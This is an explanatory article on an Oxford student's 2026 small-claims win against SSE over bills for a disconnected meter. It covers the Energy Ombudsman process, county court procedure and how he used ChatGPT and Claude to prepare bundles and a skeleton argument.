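# Lyle Hopkins v SSE: how an Oxford student with no legal training used AI to win a small claim

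## The case in outline

In July 2026 Lyle Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, won a civil case against the energy company SSE over bills for a disconnected electricity meter. He had no legal training and no lawyer. He prepared the case with two AI chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and argued it himself at Oxford County Court against a barrister for SSE. The sums were small, and the case attracted notice in the legal press mainly because of how Hopkins had prepared it. Most of what the public knows about his preparation comes from *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant* (Rose, 2026), an article in Legal Futures, a news site for lawyers.

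Hopkins had a good deal of technical experience before the dispute. According to the University of Oxford's profile *Lyle Hopkins*, he dropped out of college as a teenager to start a software company, later took a master's degree in software engineering, led a team at the network equipment maker Cisco, and worked part-time as chief technical officer of a Californian start-up. Oxford offered him a doctoral studentship in 2020, and his research applies machine learning to medical data. A second University of Oxford page, also headed *Lyle Hopkins*, lists no qualifications in law, so "no legal training" is accurate. But he did have relevant skills. He was a software engineer who, as Rose reports, already used AI a great deal, which left him better prepared than most people who receive a wrong bill.

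SSE demanded £1,091 for the old meter in a property Hopkins had moved into in 2023, and he refused to pay. The Energy Ombudsman, an independent body that decides customers' complaints against energy suppliers for free, found in his favour, but SSE still sent debt collectors after him, so he sued. Neither press report on the case reproduces his claim form, but the outcome shows its main parts. The court granted a declaration (a formal statement of the parties' legal position) that Hopkins did not owe the £1,091. It awarded him £750 for distress and inconvenience, apparently the full amount he had claimed for these, since the judge indicated that he would have allowed more. It dismissed a further claim for £250 for the effect on his credit score.

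SSE had to pay Hopkins £1,087.88, including interest and costs, according to Times Higher Education's *Oxford researcher fundraising to finish studies after bill fight* (2026). This payment is separate from the £1,091 demand, a similar amount that Hopkins no longer owed.

### Chronology

The two press reports give firm dates for the hearing and their own publication. They place other events only by year, interval or sequence.

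| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Hopkins begins his doctorate at Oxford. |
| 2023 | He moves into a property that has an old, disconnected meter alongside a working supply. Bills for the old meter follow. |
| Not reported | Hopkins complains to the Energy Ombudsman, which finds in his favour. SSE sends debt collectors after that decision. |
| Not reported | Hopkins sends SSE a letter before action, the letter that warns of court proceedings, and then starts his claim. SSE files a defence. |
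| About the end of June 2026 | By his own account, Hopkins is preparing the court documents with AI, some three weeks before the hearing. |
| Before the hearing | By his own account, SSE offers him more than the court will later award, on condition that he keeps quiet. He refuses. |
| 20 July 2026 | Hearing at Oxford County Court. Hopkins wins. |
| Three days after judgment | By his own account, Hopkins receives a new demand for the money. |
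| 26 July 2026 | Times Higher Education reports the win. |
| 15 September 2026 | Legal Futures publishes the article by Rose about the use of AI. |

Hopkins won in July, about eight weeks before Legal Futures reported the case, so its readers could mistake the win for a September judgment. Times Higher Education had covered it in the week of the hearing as a story about a student whose research had suffered and who was now raising money to finish his doctorate. It mentioned the AI in one sentence, in which Hopkins said he had used it to help build his case and his bundles, the numbered files of documents that a judge works from. Rose's September article in Legal Futures led with the AI.

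The claim probably began roughly around the end of October 2025, judging by official figures. In the first quarter of 2026 the median small claim took 37.6 weeks to get from issue to trial, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026), and the estimate counts back that far from 20 July. Half of small claims take longer, so this one may have begun earlier. Hopkins told Rose that he started with an old version of ChatGPT and moved to newer models as the case went on, which is consistent with a case of many months but does not show when it began.

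The date of the judgment is also slightly uncertain. Times Higher Education gives 20 July as the date of the hearing and had seen the written judgment by 26 July, so the judge must have ruled between those dates. If he or she ruled on the day of the hearing, the new demand arrived on 23 July.

### The county court and small claims

The County Court hears the vast majority of civil cases in England and Wales, in which one person or business claims that another has infringed their rights. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guide *County Court*, a judge, nearly always sitting without a jury, finds the facts, applies the law to them and chooses a remedy. The remedy is often money, but it can also be an injunction, which orders or forbids an act, or a declaration like the one Hopkins obtained. The court generally does not punish the losing party.

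The county court received 571,250 new claims between April and June 2026, the most in any quarter since the present statistics began in 2009, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). Few claims get as far as Hopkins's did. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 454,000 new claims, 65,000 defended claims and 13,000 trials in the last quarter of 2025, or about one trial for every 35 new claims. In most cases, the defendant never answers, the parties settle or the claimant gives up.

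A small claim is one that the court handles under a simplified set of rules called the small claims track. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Resolution of Small Claims* (2022), this is the usual route for claims worth up to £10,000. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, the chapter of the court rules that governs the track, excludes much of ordinary civil procedure, including the duty to disclose documents to the other side and most of the rules on evidence. Rule 27.8 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998) makes hearings informal and lets the judge use any method he or she considers fair, though the judge must still give reasons.

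Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A*, which supplements those rules, the hearing will generally take place in the judge's own room. The judge may question the witnesses before anyone else does, and may limit cross-examination, the questioning of a witness by the opposing side, to a fixed time or a single issue. This informality gives an opponent's barrister less opportunity than in a full trial to win on technique, and a claimant without a lawyer can do well with the right documents in order.

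Some claims are excluded from the small claims track whatever their value. They include claims for harassment relating to residential premises, an exclusion that the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2026) restated in a consultation on the rules that May. Hopkins told Rose that with a better AI model at the outset he would have claimed for harassment too. The rule couples harassment with unlawful eviction, which suggests that it is aimed at landlords, and it is not clear whether it would apply to an energy company's debt collectors. If Hopkins had added a harassment claim, he might have had to argue the point before getting the cheap and informal hearing he had.

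District judges hear nearly all small claims. They are full-time judges with at least five years of professional legal experience. Deputy district judges need the same qualification but sit part-time, for between 15 and 50 days a year. Press reports disagree about which kind of judge decided this case. Rose refers to "District Judge Walker", while Times Higher Education mentions "a deputy district judge". The order would have the same force either way, because a deputy generally has the same jurisdiction as a district judge, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *District judges*.

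People who conduct their own cases are called litigants in person, and they are the norm in small claims. *The Resolution of Small Claims* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2021) describes those with modest money claims as "by far the largest group of court users". Lord Briggs, who reviewed the structure of the civil courts in 2016, recalled in a speech ten years later that he had found access to justice for small and moderate claims very poor (Briggs, 2026). He said this was because lawyers cost too much in proportion to the sums at stake and a loser risked having to pay the other side's lawyers as well.

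The small claims track limits what one side can recover from the other, which mostly removes the second worry but makes the first worse. A winner can normally claim court fees and some expenses, but *Practice Direction 27A* allows no more than £260 for legal advice, and only where the claim includes an injunction or an order to perform a contract. Hiring a solicitor to contest a £1,091 bill through to a hearing could easily have cost Hopkins more than the bill, with no prospect of getting the money back. In any case, he told Rose that he could not afford a lawyer at the time. SSE could have sent an employee to the hearing, as any company may on this track, but it chose a barrister.

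The judgment binds only SSE and Hopkins. English courts must follow the decisions of the courts above them, and the County Court has no court below it to bind. In Piercy v Kangethe (2025), another Oxford case, District Judge Richard Lumb awarded £55,000 for an unnecessary 96-day car hire. He said he would have awarded £11,000 if he could have asked what the claimant might have done with full information from her solicitors, but higher courts had ruled that out, according to Legal Futures' *Public would be "shocked" by how credit hire works, says judge*. Another customer with a bill for a dead meter could show Judge Walker's decision to a district judge as an example, but the judge would be free to disagree with it.

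Few people get to read decisions of this kind. The judge on a small claim may give reasons as briefly as the case allows, and normally gives them aloud at the hearing. The court records the hearing, but a transcript exists only if a party pays for one. The few county court judgments that are published are numbered in sequence each year. Piercy v Kangethe was number 11 of 2025, and a dispute over a cancelled school trip, covered in Deka Chambers' *Deka caselaw update 11.12.25* (2025), a barristers' digest from that December, was number 33. Even several times that number would be tiny beside 13,000 trials in a single quarter. Hopkins did get written reasons, but they do not seem to have been published, and press coverage of the case appears to stop with the September article.

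### The evidence and SSE's response

Knowledge of the case therefore comes from two news reports. Times Higher Education saw the judgment, interviewed Hopkins and obtained a statement from SSE. Rose interviewed Hopkins and quotes several sentences of the judgment, which suggests that he also had all or much of the text. The two reports agree on the result, including the £750 and the judge's warning that further debt collection would amount to harassment.

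Only Hopkins has described which chatbot did what, how often it went wrong and how much difference it made. The passages that reporters quote from the judgment concern SSE's conduct and the quality of his paperwork. He had reasons to want the story told, having turned down a settlement because it would have silenced him, and in July he was appealing for donations. That doesn't make his account false, and he volunteered its less flattering parts, including ChatGPT's early errors and a head of claim that failed. But the account is his recollection of his own work, and nobody has published the chat logs or the documents that came out of them.

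SSE's account is even thinner. A spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the company apologised for any inconvenience to Hopkins, had "followed the appropriate processes throughout", including industry procedures, and would pay the compensation. SSE neither challenged the judgment nor accepted the judge's severe criticism that it had billed someone it knew to be a domestic customer at commercial rates. The company may well be sincere about its processes, since a large supplier can follow its billing and collection procedures exactly and still pursue a debt that does not exist. But following procedure does little to answer the finding that the customer "could not have done more" to explain the mistake.

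The spokesperson also said that SSE was "fully implementing the outcome of the associated civil matter". That seems inconsistent with the demand Hopkins says he received three days after judgment. The letter may have been sent automatically before anyone had told the billing department about the court's decision, but this is a guess.

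## The bill for a disconnected meter and the ombudsman's decision

A customer can be billed for a disconnected meter because suppliers bill accounts, and an account can stay open long after its meter has stopped working. Hopkins told Times Higher Education that the dead meter in his new home came from an "old, failed conversion", presumably an earlier attempt to divide or adapt the building. Neither press report covers how the charges arose, but the way the electricity market keeps its records suggests a likely explanation.

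### How a dead meter runs up a debt

Each electricity supply point in Great Britain has its own meter point administration number (MPAN), which customers usually call the supply number. It identifies the place where electricity enters a property, not the meter, so it stays the same when an engineer replaces the meter and can remain registered after the meter is disconnected. The industry's registers list one supplier against each number. That supplier keeps the account until another takes it over or the local network operator, which runs the cables, closes the number. If a builder splits a house into two flats and a later owner turns it back into one home, someone has to get the second number closed. Otherwise the registers still show a second property, and the supplier keeps looking for a customer there.

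That is the usual mechanism, but the reports on Hopkins's case confirm only the disconnected meter and the bills. The old supply number was probably still open with SSE as its supplier, since SSE could hardly have billed him for it otherwise.

A supplier also needs a legal basis for charging someone who never signed up. When a supplier provides electricity to premises without an agreed contract, Schedule 6 to the Electricity Act 1989 treats the occupier as having made one, called a deemed contract, from the moment the supply began. The rule is needed because people who move into a house use electricity before they have chosen a supplier, and someone has to pay for it. Neither report mentions a deemed contract, but it was the most likely basis for SSE's demand, since nothing in them suggests that Hopkins ever agreed to buy electricity through the old meter.

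The argument for charging under a deemed contract was weak, because such a contract arises from a supply of electricity and a disconnected meter delivers none. A supplier can reasonably charge for an empty flat where the power is on, because the electricity is available to use. That argument is much harder to make for a disconnected meter. The passages of the judgment that reporters quote do not show whether the judge decided the case on this ground.

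Once an account is open, the debt can grow even if nobody uses electricity, because the supplier adds a standing charge, a fixed daily amount for having a connection. The charge for units used should be zero on a dead meter. But a supplier without readings estimates them, often from past use at the address, and can keep billing for electricity nobody used until someone sends a reading it accepts. A photograph of a meter whose reading hasn't changed disproves the estimated use but doesn't remove the standing charge.

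Neither report breaks down the £1,091 that SSE demanded. Over three years, it comes to about £1 a day, which a business standing charge alone could explain. Charges for estimated use could have reached the same sum much sooner. Hopkins told Times Higher Education only that the debt "just kept racking up".

He also said that he had tried to change suppliers and asked SSE for advice, but that the company did not seem to deal with the problem. The report does not explain why the switch failed. Suppliers can often block a switch while a customer owes them money, so the disputed debt may have kept him with SSE. Moving the old meter to another company would not have solved the problem anyway, because the supply number would still have been open. Normally, the registered supplier arranges with the network operator to close it. An occupier can report the mistake and send evidence, but cannot correct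 the register himself.

### Household and business rates

The judge's harshest comments concerned the rates. Suppliers sell electricity to households and businesses on different terms, and under the standard conditions of a supply licence, which terms apply depends on how the customer uses the premises. A home where people use electricity wholly or mainly for domestic purposes counts as domestic, however the supplier has labelled the account.

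The energy regulator, Ofgem, caps the unit rate and standing charge for households on a supplier's default tariff. Business customers have no such cap, and those who have not negotiated a contract often pay some of the highest rates on the market. During Hopkins's dispute, households also paid only 5% VAT on electricity, while the standard rate for businesses was 20%, with an exception for very small users. The government has since removed VAT from household electricity bills, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system* (2026). Households also have stronger protection when they fall into debt. For example, a supplier must consider what they can afford to repay and faces tighter limits on cutting them off.

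According to Rose, District Judge Walker wrote that SSE seemed interested only in billing Hopkins "for two accounts and at commercial rates", even though it knew he was a domestic customer in a single property. The judge presented this as an impression from the evidence and the chronology, but expressly found that Hopkins could not have done more to inform the company. A supplier that inherits a bad record can make an innocent mistake with its first bill, but in the judge's view SSE kept billing after it knew the facts.

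"Two accounts" probably means one for each meter, so SSE would have been supplying the working meter as well. That would fit Hopkins's remark to Times Higher Education that his bills were about three times what they should have been, since a second account and a higher rate could together produce that increase. He did not explain how he reached that figure, and neither report makes clear whether SSE charged commercial rates on both accounts.

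### Which SSE company sent the bills

SSE was an unusual company to be billing a household in England in 2023. In January 2020 it had sold its household supply business in Great Britain, with about 3.5 million customers, to its rival OVO for £500 million, but kept its business customers. A household that received SSE bills three years later had most likely been recorded as a customer of a company that sells to businesses.

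OVO kept using the SSE name for some of the customers it had bought while it moved them to its own systems, so the name alone doesn't identify the defendant. But an SSE spokesperson answered Times Higher Education's questions about Hopkins and said that compensation would be paid, and the coverage never mentions OVO. The magazine calls the defendant "SSE Energy", Rose calls it SSE, and neither gives a registered company name. SSE's business supply company is SSE Energy Supply Limited, so it is the most likely defendant, but only the court papers could confirm this.

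The sale therefore probably helps to explain the commercial rates. If SSE's remaining customers in Great Britain were businesses, its systems would have put Hopkins on a business tariff by default, and its staff may have had no household tariff to move him to. The "failed conversion" may also have contributed. If a developer or a business had arranged the old supply, the register could have listed it as non-domestic from the start. Both suggestions are inferences. Neither excuses SSE, because it could have closed the account on the disconnected meter whatever the tariff.

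### Taking a complaint to the Energy Ombudsman

Hopkins refused to pay for the disconnected meter and took the dispute to the Energy Ombudsman. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's consultation paper *Fairer, Faster Redress in the Energy Market* (2025), the ombudsman is a non-profit company that Ofgem has approved to settle complaints about suppliers. Suppliers must by law belong to such a scheme, and the ombudsman runs the only one in the retail energy market. Hopkins could also have complained with a business account, because the ombudsman accepts complaints from small businesses. Since December 2024, the definition of a small business has covered 99% of all firms.

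A customer has to complain to the supplier first. According to the Energy Ombudsman's *Our process*, the supplier then has up to eight weeks to resolve the matter. The customer can go to the ombudsman sooner if the supplier sends a deadlock letter to confirm that it can offer nothing more. Many people never learn that they can go to the ombudsman. Suppliers must tell customers about it once a complaint is eight weeks old, but in the second quarter of 2025 the ombudsman found evidence that they had done so correctly in only 45.1% of the cases that reached it.

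The ombudsman then collects evidence from both sides and usually decides within six weeks of receiving it. It aims to put customers back in the position they were in before the problem arose, so it can order a supplier to correct a bill as well as pay money. The maximum award depends on the type of company. For an energy broker, for example, it is £10,000. The average remedy is much smaller, at £145. The court later awarded Hopkins about five times that for distress and inconvenience alone.

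The ombudsman's decision binds the supplier only if the customer accepts it, and the supplier then has 28 days to comply. A customer who rejects the decision can still go to court. If every stage takes its full normal time, a complaint lasts 18 weeks: eight with the supplier, six with the ombudsman and four for the remedy.

Suppliers have a financial reason to settle before this point because they pay the ombudsman a fee for each case. They estimate the total cost of a dispute at about £750, half of it in fees, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's consultation response, *Fairer, faster redress in the energy market* (2026). On that estimate, defending the £1,091 bill before the ombudsman would have cost SSE more than two-thirds of what it was trying to collect.

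The ombudsman found in Hopkins's favour, but debt collectors still came, and Rose reports that SSE's later conduct made matters worse. The reports omit the date of the decision, what the ombudsman ordered, and whether Hopkins formally accepted it, so it is unclear whether SSE complied. If the ombudsman told SSE to cancel the debt and Hopkins accepted, SSE clearly breached the decision by sending collectors after the deadline. If the order was narrower, such as to pay compensation and review the account, SSE could have followed it fully and still left the debt on its system.

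### When a supplier does not comply

The Energy Ombudsman's *Our Response to Ofgem’s Investigation in OVO* (2024) describes the ombudsman's decisions as "legally binding". Suppliers are bound by contract, through a framework agreement, but the ombudsman has no power to enforce its decisions and cannot take a supplier to court on a customer's behalf. It can charge the supplier a monthly fee for each overdue remedy, starting at £50 and rising to £100 when the failures are more widespread, and it keeps the money to cover its administrative costs. It can also report the supplier to Ofgem, but Ofgem concentrates on patterns of failure and does not pursue individual cases, so a customer whose supplier ignores a decision has to sue to have it carried out.

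The government acknowledged this problem in its 2025 consultation paper, writing that customers should not have to go through the stress of a court case after an already long process. It also considered how other ombudsmen deal with it. The Property Ombudsman, which handles complaints about estate and letting agents, can threaten to expel a firm from its scheme. An energy supplier has no other scheme to join, so expelling it would leave its customers without an ombudsman. The Housing Ombudsman can, with a minister's permission, ask a court to enforce its decision like a court order, though it has never used this power. The government decided that the energy sector did not need an equivalent for now.

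In 2024 the ombudsman made roughly 93,000 decisions, and suppliers carried out about 92% of them on time. They were late with just over 7% and had not fully carried out just under 1%. That left around 7,500 customers whose remedy was late, including almost a thousand who were still waiting for it. When a supplier was late without permission, the customer typically waited a little over two extra weeks.

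The rate got worse in 2025, when 11% of remedies were late or still outstanding. The ombudsman had agreed to an extension in just under half of those cases. It granted 2,905 extensions, which suggests that around 6,000 remedies were late or incomplete. If so, the number of affected customers fell even though the proportion rose, because the ombudsman was handling fewer disputes. Compliance also varies a lot between suppliers, but these figures cover the whole market and do not show how SSE performed.

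Suppliers told the government that much of the delay was caused by unclear or unworkable decisions and by their dependence on others, such as metering agents and network operators. The government reviewed their evidence and concluded that unworkable decisions did not explain the failures. The point about third parties has some force in a case like Hopkins's, since a network operator may need to act to close an old supply number, but SSE could have stopped its own debt collectors without anyone's help.

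Ofgem's case against OVO, which had bought SSE's household customers, gives an idea of how much has to go wrong before the regulator steps in. The ombudsman told Ofgem that OVO was struggling to carry out the ombudsman's decisions and that the problem was getting worse. The Extra Help Unit, a Citizens Advice service for vulnerable energy customers, reported that OVO was leaving an unusual number of the unit's cases open for too long. Ofgem began to examine the company in July 2023. OVO attributed the problems to weak operational controls, poor visibility of its own data, inexperienced staff and manual complaint handling.

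OVO identified 1,395 customers, 706 of them vulnerable, whose complaints it had handled too slowly or whose remedies it had not delivered. According to Ofgem's *OVO compensates customers for failing to resolve customer complaints*, the company agreed to pay them £378,512 in compensation, an average of about £271 each. In September 2024 it also paid £2 million into the Energy Industry Voluntary Redress Scheme, a fund for energy-related good causes, to reflect the harm and deter a repetition. The regulator can therefore make non-compliance expensive, but this result took 14 months and well over a thousand affected customers. A single customer with a dead meter could not have expected the same attention.

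### The 2026 reforms

The government announced its plans for the ombudsman on 17 June 2026, about five weeks before Hopkins's hearing. It had proposed cutting the eight-week wait to four weeks, but chose six after suppliers objected that they would lose the chance to settle complaints themselves. Suppliers' own figures supported some reduction, because suppliers resolve around 80% of household complaints in the first four weeks and make slow progress after that.

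| | During Hopkins's dispute | Decision of June 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a customer can go to the ombudsman | 8 weeks, or a deadlock letter | 6 weeks, or a deadlock letter | Unclear whether the change has begun; expected by the time the Energy Independence Bill becomes law |
| Ombudsman's normal time to decide | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | Ofgem to assess; expected by the time the Energy Independence Bill becomes law |
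| Supplier's time to comply | 28 days | No change | 28 days |
| If the supplier is late | Monthly fee to the ombudsman | Compensation to the customer | Needs legislation |
| Legal standing of a decision | Binding by contract | Clearer standing in law and a clearer route to court | Needs legislation |

Ofgem and the ombudsman can shorten the waiting times without a new Act. The government asked them to do so as soon as reasonably possible, and no later than when its Energy Independence Bill becomes law. The Energy Ombudsman's undated customer guidance gives the old eight-week limit, so it is unclear whether the shorter wait has begun.

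Penalties for suppliers that ignore a decision are further off. The bill was introduced in the House of Commons on 4 November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), and had its second reading, the first full debate, on 2 December. It still has to go through detailed scrutiny and the House of Lords. It also may not contain the new powers. In June the government said it would use the bill for several of the reforms, but it did not mention the ombudsman when it announced the December debate. The End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Energy Independence Bill introduced into Parliament* (2026) lists powers for Ofgem to ban bonuses and sanction bosses when firms fail their customers, but does not mention the ombudsman either. The bill is more than 300 pages long, and neither summary covers everything in it.

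In July 2026, Ofgem (2026) made a smaller change by publishing a framework for its dealings with the ombudsman. It includes monthly meetings and a section on whether suppliers are carrying out remedies. The framework may help Ofgem notice another case like OVO's sooner, but it gives individual customers no right they can enforce.

The reforms' shorter deadlines would have done little to spare Hopkins his claim. They would have shortened a dispute that ran from 2023 to July 2026 by at most four weeks, and he won at the ombudsman under the old timetable anyway. The deadlines will matter more to people who give up. In 2024 the consumer group Which? estimated that about 1.2 million energy customers were £166 million worse off because they had given up trying to resolve their problems.

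Compensation for late compliance would have had a better chance of working. The government has not fixed the amounts, but its 2025 paper gave the example of £50 a month, rising to £100 after three months, paid to the customer. At those rates, a remedy a year overdue would cost the supplier £1,050, almost as much as SSE was demanding from Hopkins. A company comparing the costs of pursuing and dropping the debt would then have had good reason to drop it. This assumes that the ombudsman had ordered SSE to cancel the debt and that someone at SSE was comparing the costs. Hopkins says that a new demand arrived three days after he won in court. The fault may therefore have been in a billing system that nobody had corrected, in which case a monthly penalty might also have gone unnoticed for a while.

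Clearer legal standing for the ombudsman's decisions is the change that would have helped Hopkins most, if he had still needed to sue. He went to court with a decision in his favour but still had to prove his case with documents when SSE challenged it. If the law had let him ask a court simply to enforce the ombudsman's order, he might have needed little more than the decision, his acceptance of it and a letter from the debt collectors.

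## How the claim was prepared and argued

The ombudsman's decision did not stop the debt collectors, so Hopkins had to prove his case again in court. A small claim can go through seven stages: a letter before action, a claim form, a defence, mediation, directions from the court, an exchange of evidence and a hearing. Press coverage of his case deals mainly with the evidence and the hearing, but the court rules set out much of what happens at the other stages.

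### From the letter to the defence

Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction* on pre-action conduct, a claimant should write to the other side before going to court. The letter should give the basis of the claim, summarise the facts, say what the claimant wants and show how he calculated any sum of money. The defendant should reply within 14 days in a simple case and within three months in a very complex one. The reply should say which facts the defendant disputes and why. Both sides should exchange their key documents.

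Under the same guidance, a court case is a last resort. The parties should first consider negotiation, mediation or an ombudsman, and if one of them refuses without good reason, the court can order that party to pay extra costs. Hopkins had already been to the ombudsman and won, so SSE had little basis for arguing that he had gone to court too soon.

A claimant then fills in Form N1, the claim form, and the court sends a copy to the defendant, according to the European e-Justice Portal, an EU website that describes national court procedures. The English law firm Cripps says in its *Guide to dealing with a small claim* that claims for money alone go to a central office, while a claimant who also wants another remedy can start at any County Court hearing centre. Money claims can also be made online. It isn't known which route Hopkins took.

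The claim form limits what the claimant can win. Once the defendant has received it, the claimant can normally change it only with the defendant's agreement or the court's permission. Hopkins seems to have written his claim early on, with an older chatbot, and he later wished he had asked for more.

SSE's next step was to file a defence. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 16*, a defendant must admit each allegation, deny it, or state that it can do neither and requires the claimant to prove it. If it denies an allegation, it must give reasons, along with its own version of events if it has one. According to *Contents of defence* (2022), the published text of the rule, an allegation the defendant does not answer usually counts as admitted. The main exception is when the defendant makes its case on that issue clear elsewhere in the defence. The claimant must also prove any sum of money he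 claims unless the defendant expressly admits it. Someone must sign a statement that the contents of the defence are true.

The small claims track drops many of the ordinary rules but keeps these, so a claimant who understands them can go through a defence line by line and work out which facts he still has to prove.

### Mediation and directions

Most people with a small claim for money must now try mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides look for a settlement. The courts service runs the sessions for free, usually by telephone. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51ZE* makes referral automatic in a pilot scheme that covers claims issued from 22 May 2024 and runs until 6 April 2027. Neither side has to settle, but if the case goes to a hearing, the judge must consider whether to penalise a party who did not attend.

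The scheme applies only to claims for a specified sum of money and nothing else. Hopkins also obtained a declaration. If he asked for it on his claim form, his case probably fell outside the scheme and under the ordinary rule in *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, under which a claim goes to mediation only if all the parties agree. If he used the online money service, he would have had to take part in mediation. Neither press report mentions mediation. SSE made the settlement offer that he refused, but it could have done so by letter or email.

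After the defendant files a defence, the court sends both sides a questionnaire, Form N180, and assigns the claim to a track. It then gives directions on how to prepare for the hearing. Under the Ministry of Justice's standard directions for small claims, each party must send the court and the other side every document it intends to rely on, normally at least 14 days before the hearing, and bring the originals on the day. Anyone who ignores the directions risks an adjournment and an order to pay the resulting costs. These directions are still in force, as the Ministry's *196th Update* to the practice directions, which began to take effect in October 2026, did not change them.

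On the standard timetable, documents for a hearing on 20 July would have been due 14 days earlier, on 6 July. Hopkins recalled preparing the court documents about three weeks before the hearing, around 29 June, which would have left him about a week. The Ministry of Justice rules require only 21 days' notice of a hearing, so a claimant given the minimum also has seven days to prepare evidence.

In a small claim, each side discloses only the documents it wants to use, so SSE did not have to hand over its internal notes about the meter or its instructions to the debt collectors. Hopkins therefore depended on his own records. He had many, since much of the dispute seems to have taken place by email.

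### Putting the claimant to proof

According to Rose, the judge noted that Hopkins had produced the necessary documents where SSE had put him to proof. A defendant who puts a claimant to proof, the third response in the rule, neither accepts nor contests a fact and leaves the claimant to prove it. A claimant with no evidence then loses the point even if it is true.

A defendant can do this in one sentence of a defence, and that sentence can send the claimant back through three years of bills, emails and photographs. If he has a lawyer, he pays for that work and recovers almost none of the money on the small claims track. If he has no lawyer, he may not realise that he has to do it. In *The content of defences*, the barrister Bickford Smith describes blanket refusals to admit anything as standard boilerplate and doubts whether they comply with the rule, which lets a defendant require proof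 only of facts that it is *unable* to admit or deny.

In SPI North v Swiss Post, a dispute between two postal companies, the Court of Appeal considered whether a defendant must make reasonable enquiries of third parties before it says that it is "unable" to admit or deny something, as Gatehouse Chambers' *When is a Defendant Actually ‘Unable’ to Admit or Deny* (2019) explains. The court held that it need not. But it also held that a defendant is not "unable" to answer if it already knows the answer, or could quickly find it in documents it has at hand.

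That test would have been difficult for SSE. The coverage does not say which facts SSE required Hopkins to prove. The likely ones are that the old meter was disconnected, that the building was a single home and that he lived there as an ordinary household customer. The judge found that SSE knew the last two, and that Hopkins had done all he could to inform it. If SSE required him to prove either of those, it was asking for evidence of something it already knew. But Hopkins did not need to argue about the rule, because he had documentary evidence.

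AI probably helped Hopkins most in finding the document that proved each fact SSE had not admitted. This work requires patience more than legal knowledge, and a language model can search a large file of correspondence in minutes. If claimants can do this easily, defendants gain less from demanding proof of everything.

### The disputed letter before action

Hopkins told Rose that he had corrected several errors in SSE's defence. For example, SSE stated that it had not received his letter before action. Hopkins pointed to SSE's own emails, which by his account showed that the company had received the letter and replied to it.

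The point could have cost Hopkins money, because a court can make a claimant who sues without warning pay some of the other side's costs, or can reduce the interest on his award. Judges are unlikely to mind a minor slip in the letter, but sending no letter is more serious. SSE's denial also made Hopkins look unreasonable, as if he had sued before giving the company a chance to put things right.

The emails were better evidence than a copy of the letter. A copy shows that Hopkins wrote the letter, and a message in his sent folder shows that he sent it, but SSE could still have said it never arrived. A reply from SSE rules that out, and SSE could not easily dispute that its own email was authentic. Hopkins should have had the letter making the claim and the reply in his bundle anyway, since the standard directions say the papers should include both.

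By his account, the denial failed. The passages of the judgment that reporters quote do not mention the letter, so it is unclear whether the judge made a formal finding about it. But he awarded Hopkins interest and costs, which suggests he did not think Hopkins had skipped this stage. The mistake may also have damaged the rest of SSE's defence, since wrongly denying receipt of a letter it had answered would give a judge some reason to check its other statements more carefully.

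SSE may have made this mistake innocently. Large companies often have one team answering complaints and another, or an outside law firm, handling court claims, so whoever drafted the defence may not have seen the emails. That would fit with SSE's wider difficulty in acting on what Hopkins had told it. But SSE could have found the emails by searching its own records, so under the Court of Appeal's test it had no excuse for the mistake.

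It is not clear whether Hopkins or a chatbot noticed the contradiction, though Hopkins would probably have remembered getting a reply. A model would have been more useful for catching smaller errors that a tired reader misses in a long document, such as a wrong date or a misquoted meter reading.

### The four documents

Rose reports that Hopkins used AI "to prepare the entire small claim", and lists four documents: a bundle, a skeleton argument, a supplemental bundle and a plan for cross-examination. In July Hopkins had described the AI's role more modestly to Times Higher Education, saying it helped him build his bundles and his case. The two descriptions are compatible if "prepare" means that he worked on everything with a chatbot, but not if it means that the chatbot did the work, which is unlikely given the hours he says he spent on the case.

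The first document was a paginated bundle of more than 100 pages. A bundle lets the judge, the barrister and the claimant all turn to the same page, which matters when a judge may have only an hour or two for a case. It normally has an index and runs in date order. In a billing dispute, it usually holds the bills, the correspondence, photographs of the meter and any ombudsman's decision.

Much of this work suits a language model. It can read a long email chain, pick out the dates, summarise each message in a line, spot duplicates and draft an index or a chronology. Ordinary PDF software can number the pages. The claimant still has to find the documents, and only he is likely to know that a telephone call took place or that a letter is missing. He must also decide what to leave out, because the important pages are hard to find in a bundle that includes everything.

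A chatbot's mistakes in a bundle are relatively easy to catch. If it gives the wrong date for a bill in the index, anyone can check the bill. The evidence consists of documents that existed before the chatbot was involved, many of them written by SSE. Preparing a bundle is therefore a safer use of AI than writing a legal argument, provided the claimant includes the original documents and does not rely on the chatbot's summaries.

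The second document was a skeleton argument with authorities, which are the decided cases and legislation that support each point. A skeleton argument sets out what the claimant wants, why the law entitles him to it, and where in the bundle to find the proof. The standard directions for small claims do not require one, so Hopkins seems to have done more than he had to. A good one can greatly help a claimant without a lawyer, because he can put his argument in a sensible order beforehand instead of improvising at the hearing.

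Language models are good at structuring a skeleton argument, writing it in fluent legal prose and suggesting cases to look at. But they can also invent a case, or cite a real one for a point the court did not decide, and a person without legal training may not notice. Hopkins advised other consumers to check every reference and case that an AI quotes. A careful reader without a law degree can find the judgment in a public database and read the relevant passage, but deciding whether it supports the argument is harder.

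The user also has to cut the chatbot's drafts, because it will produce as many pages as they ask for. *Will AI Replace Lawyers* (Lee, 2026) discusses a 300-page skeleton argument written with ChatGPT, about three times the length of Hopkins's whole bundle of evidence. A judge with limited time for a small claim is unlikely to read such a document closely. The length of Hopkins's skeleton and the authorities he cited are not public.

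The third document, the supplemental bundle, answered evidence that SSE had served late. Hopkins says he had the bundle ready within a day. Someone in his position could ask the judge to ignore the late evidence, but this may fail because judges on this track have wide freedom to decide what is fair. They could also ask for the hearing to be postponed, which may mean waiting for months with debt collectors still active. Answering the evidence keeps the hearing date, but it takes time that a person with a job or a doctorate may not have.

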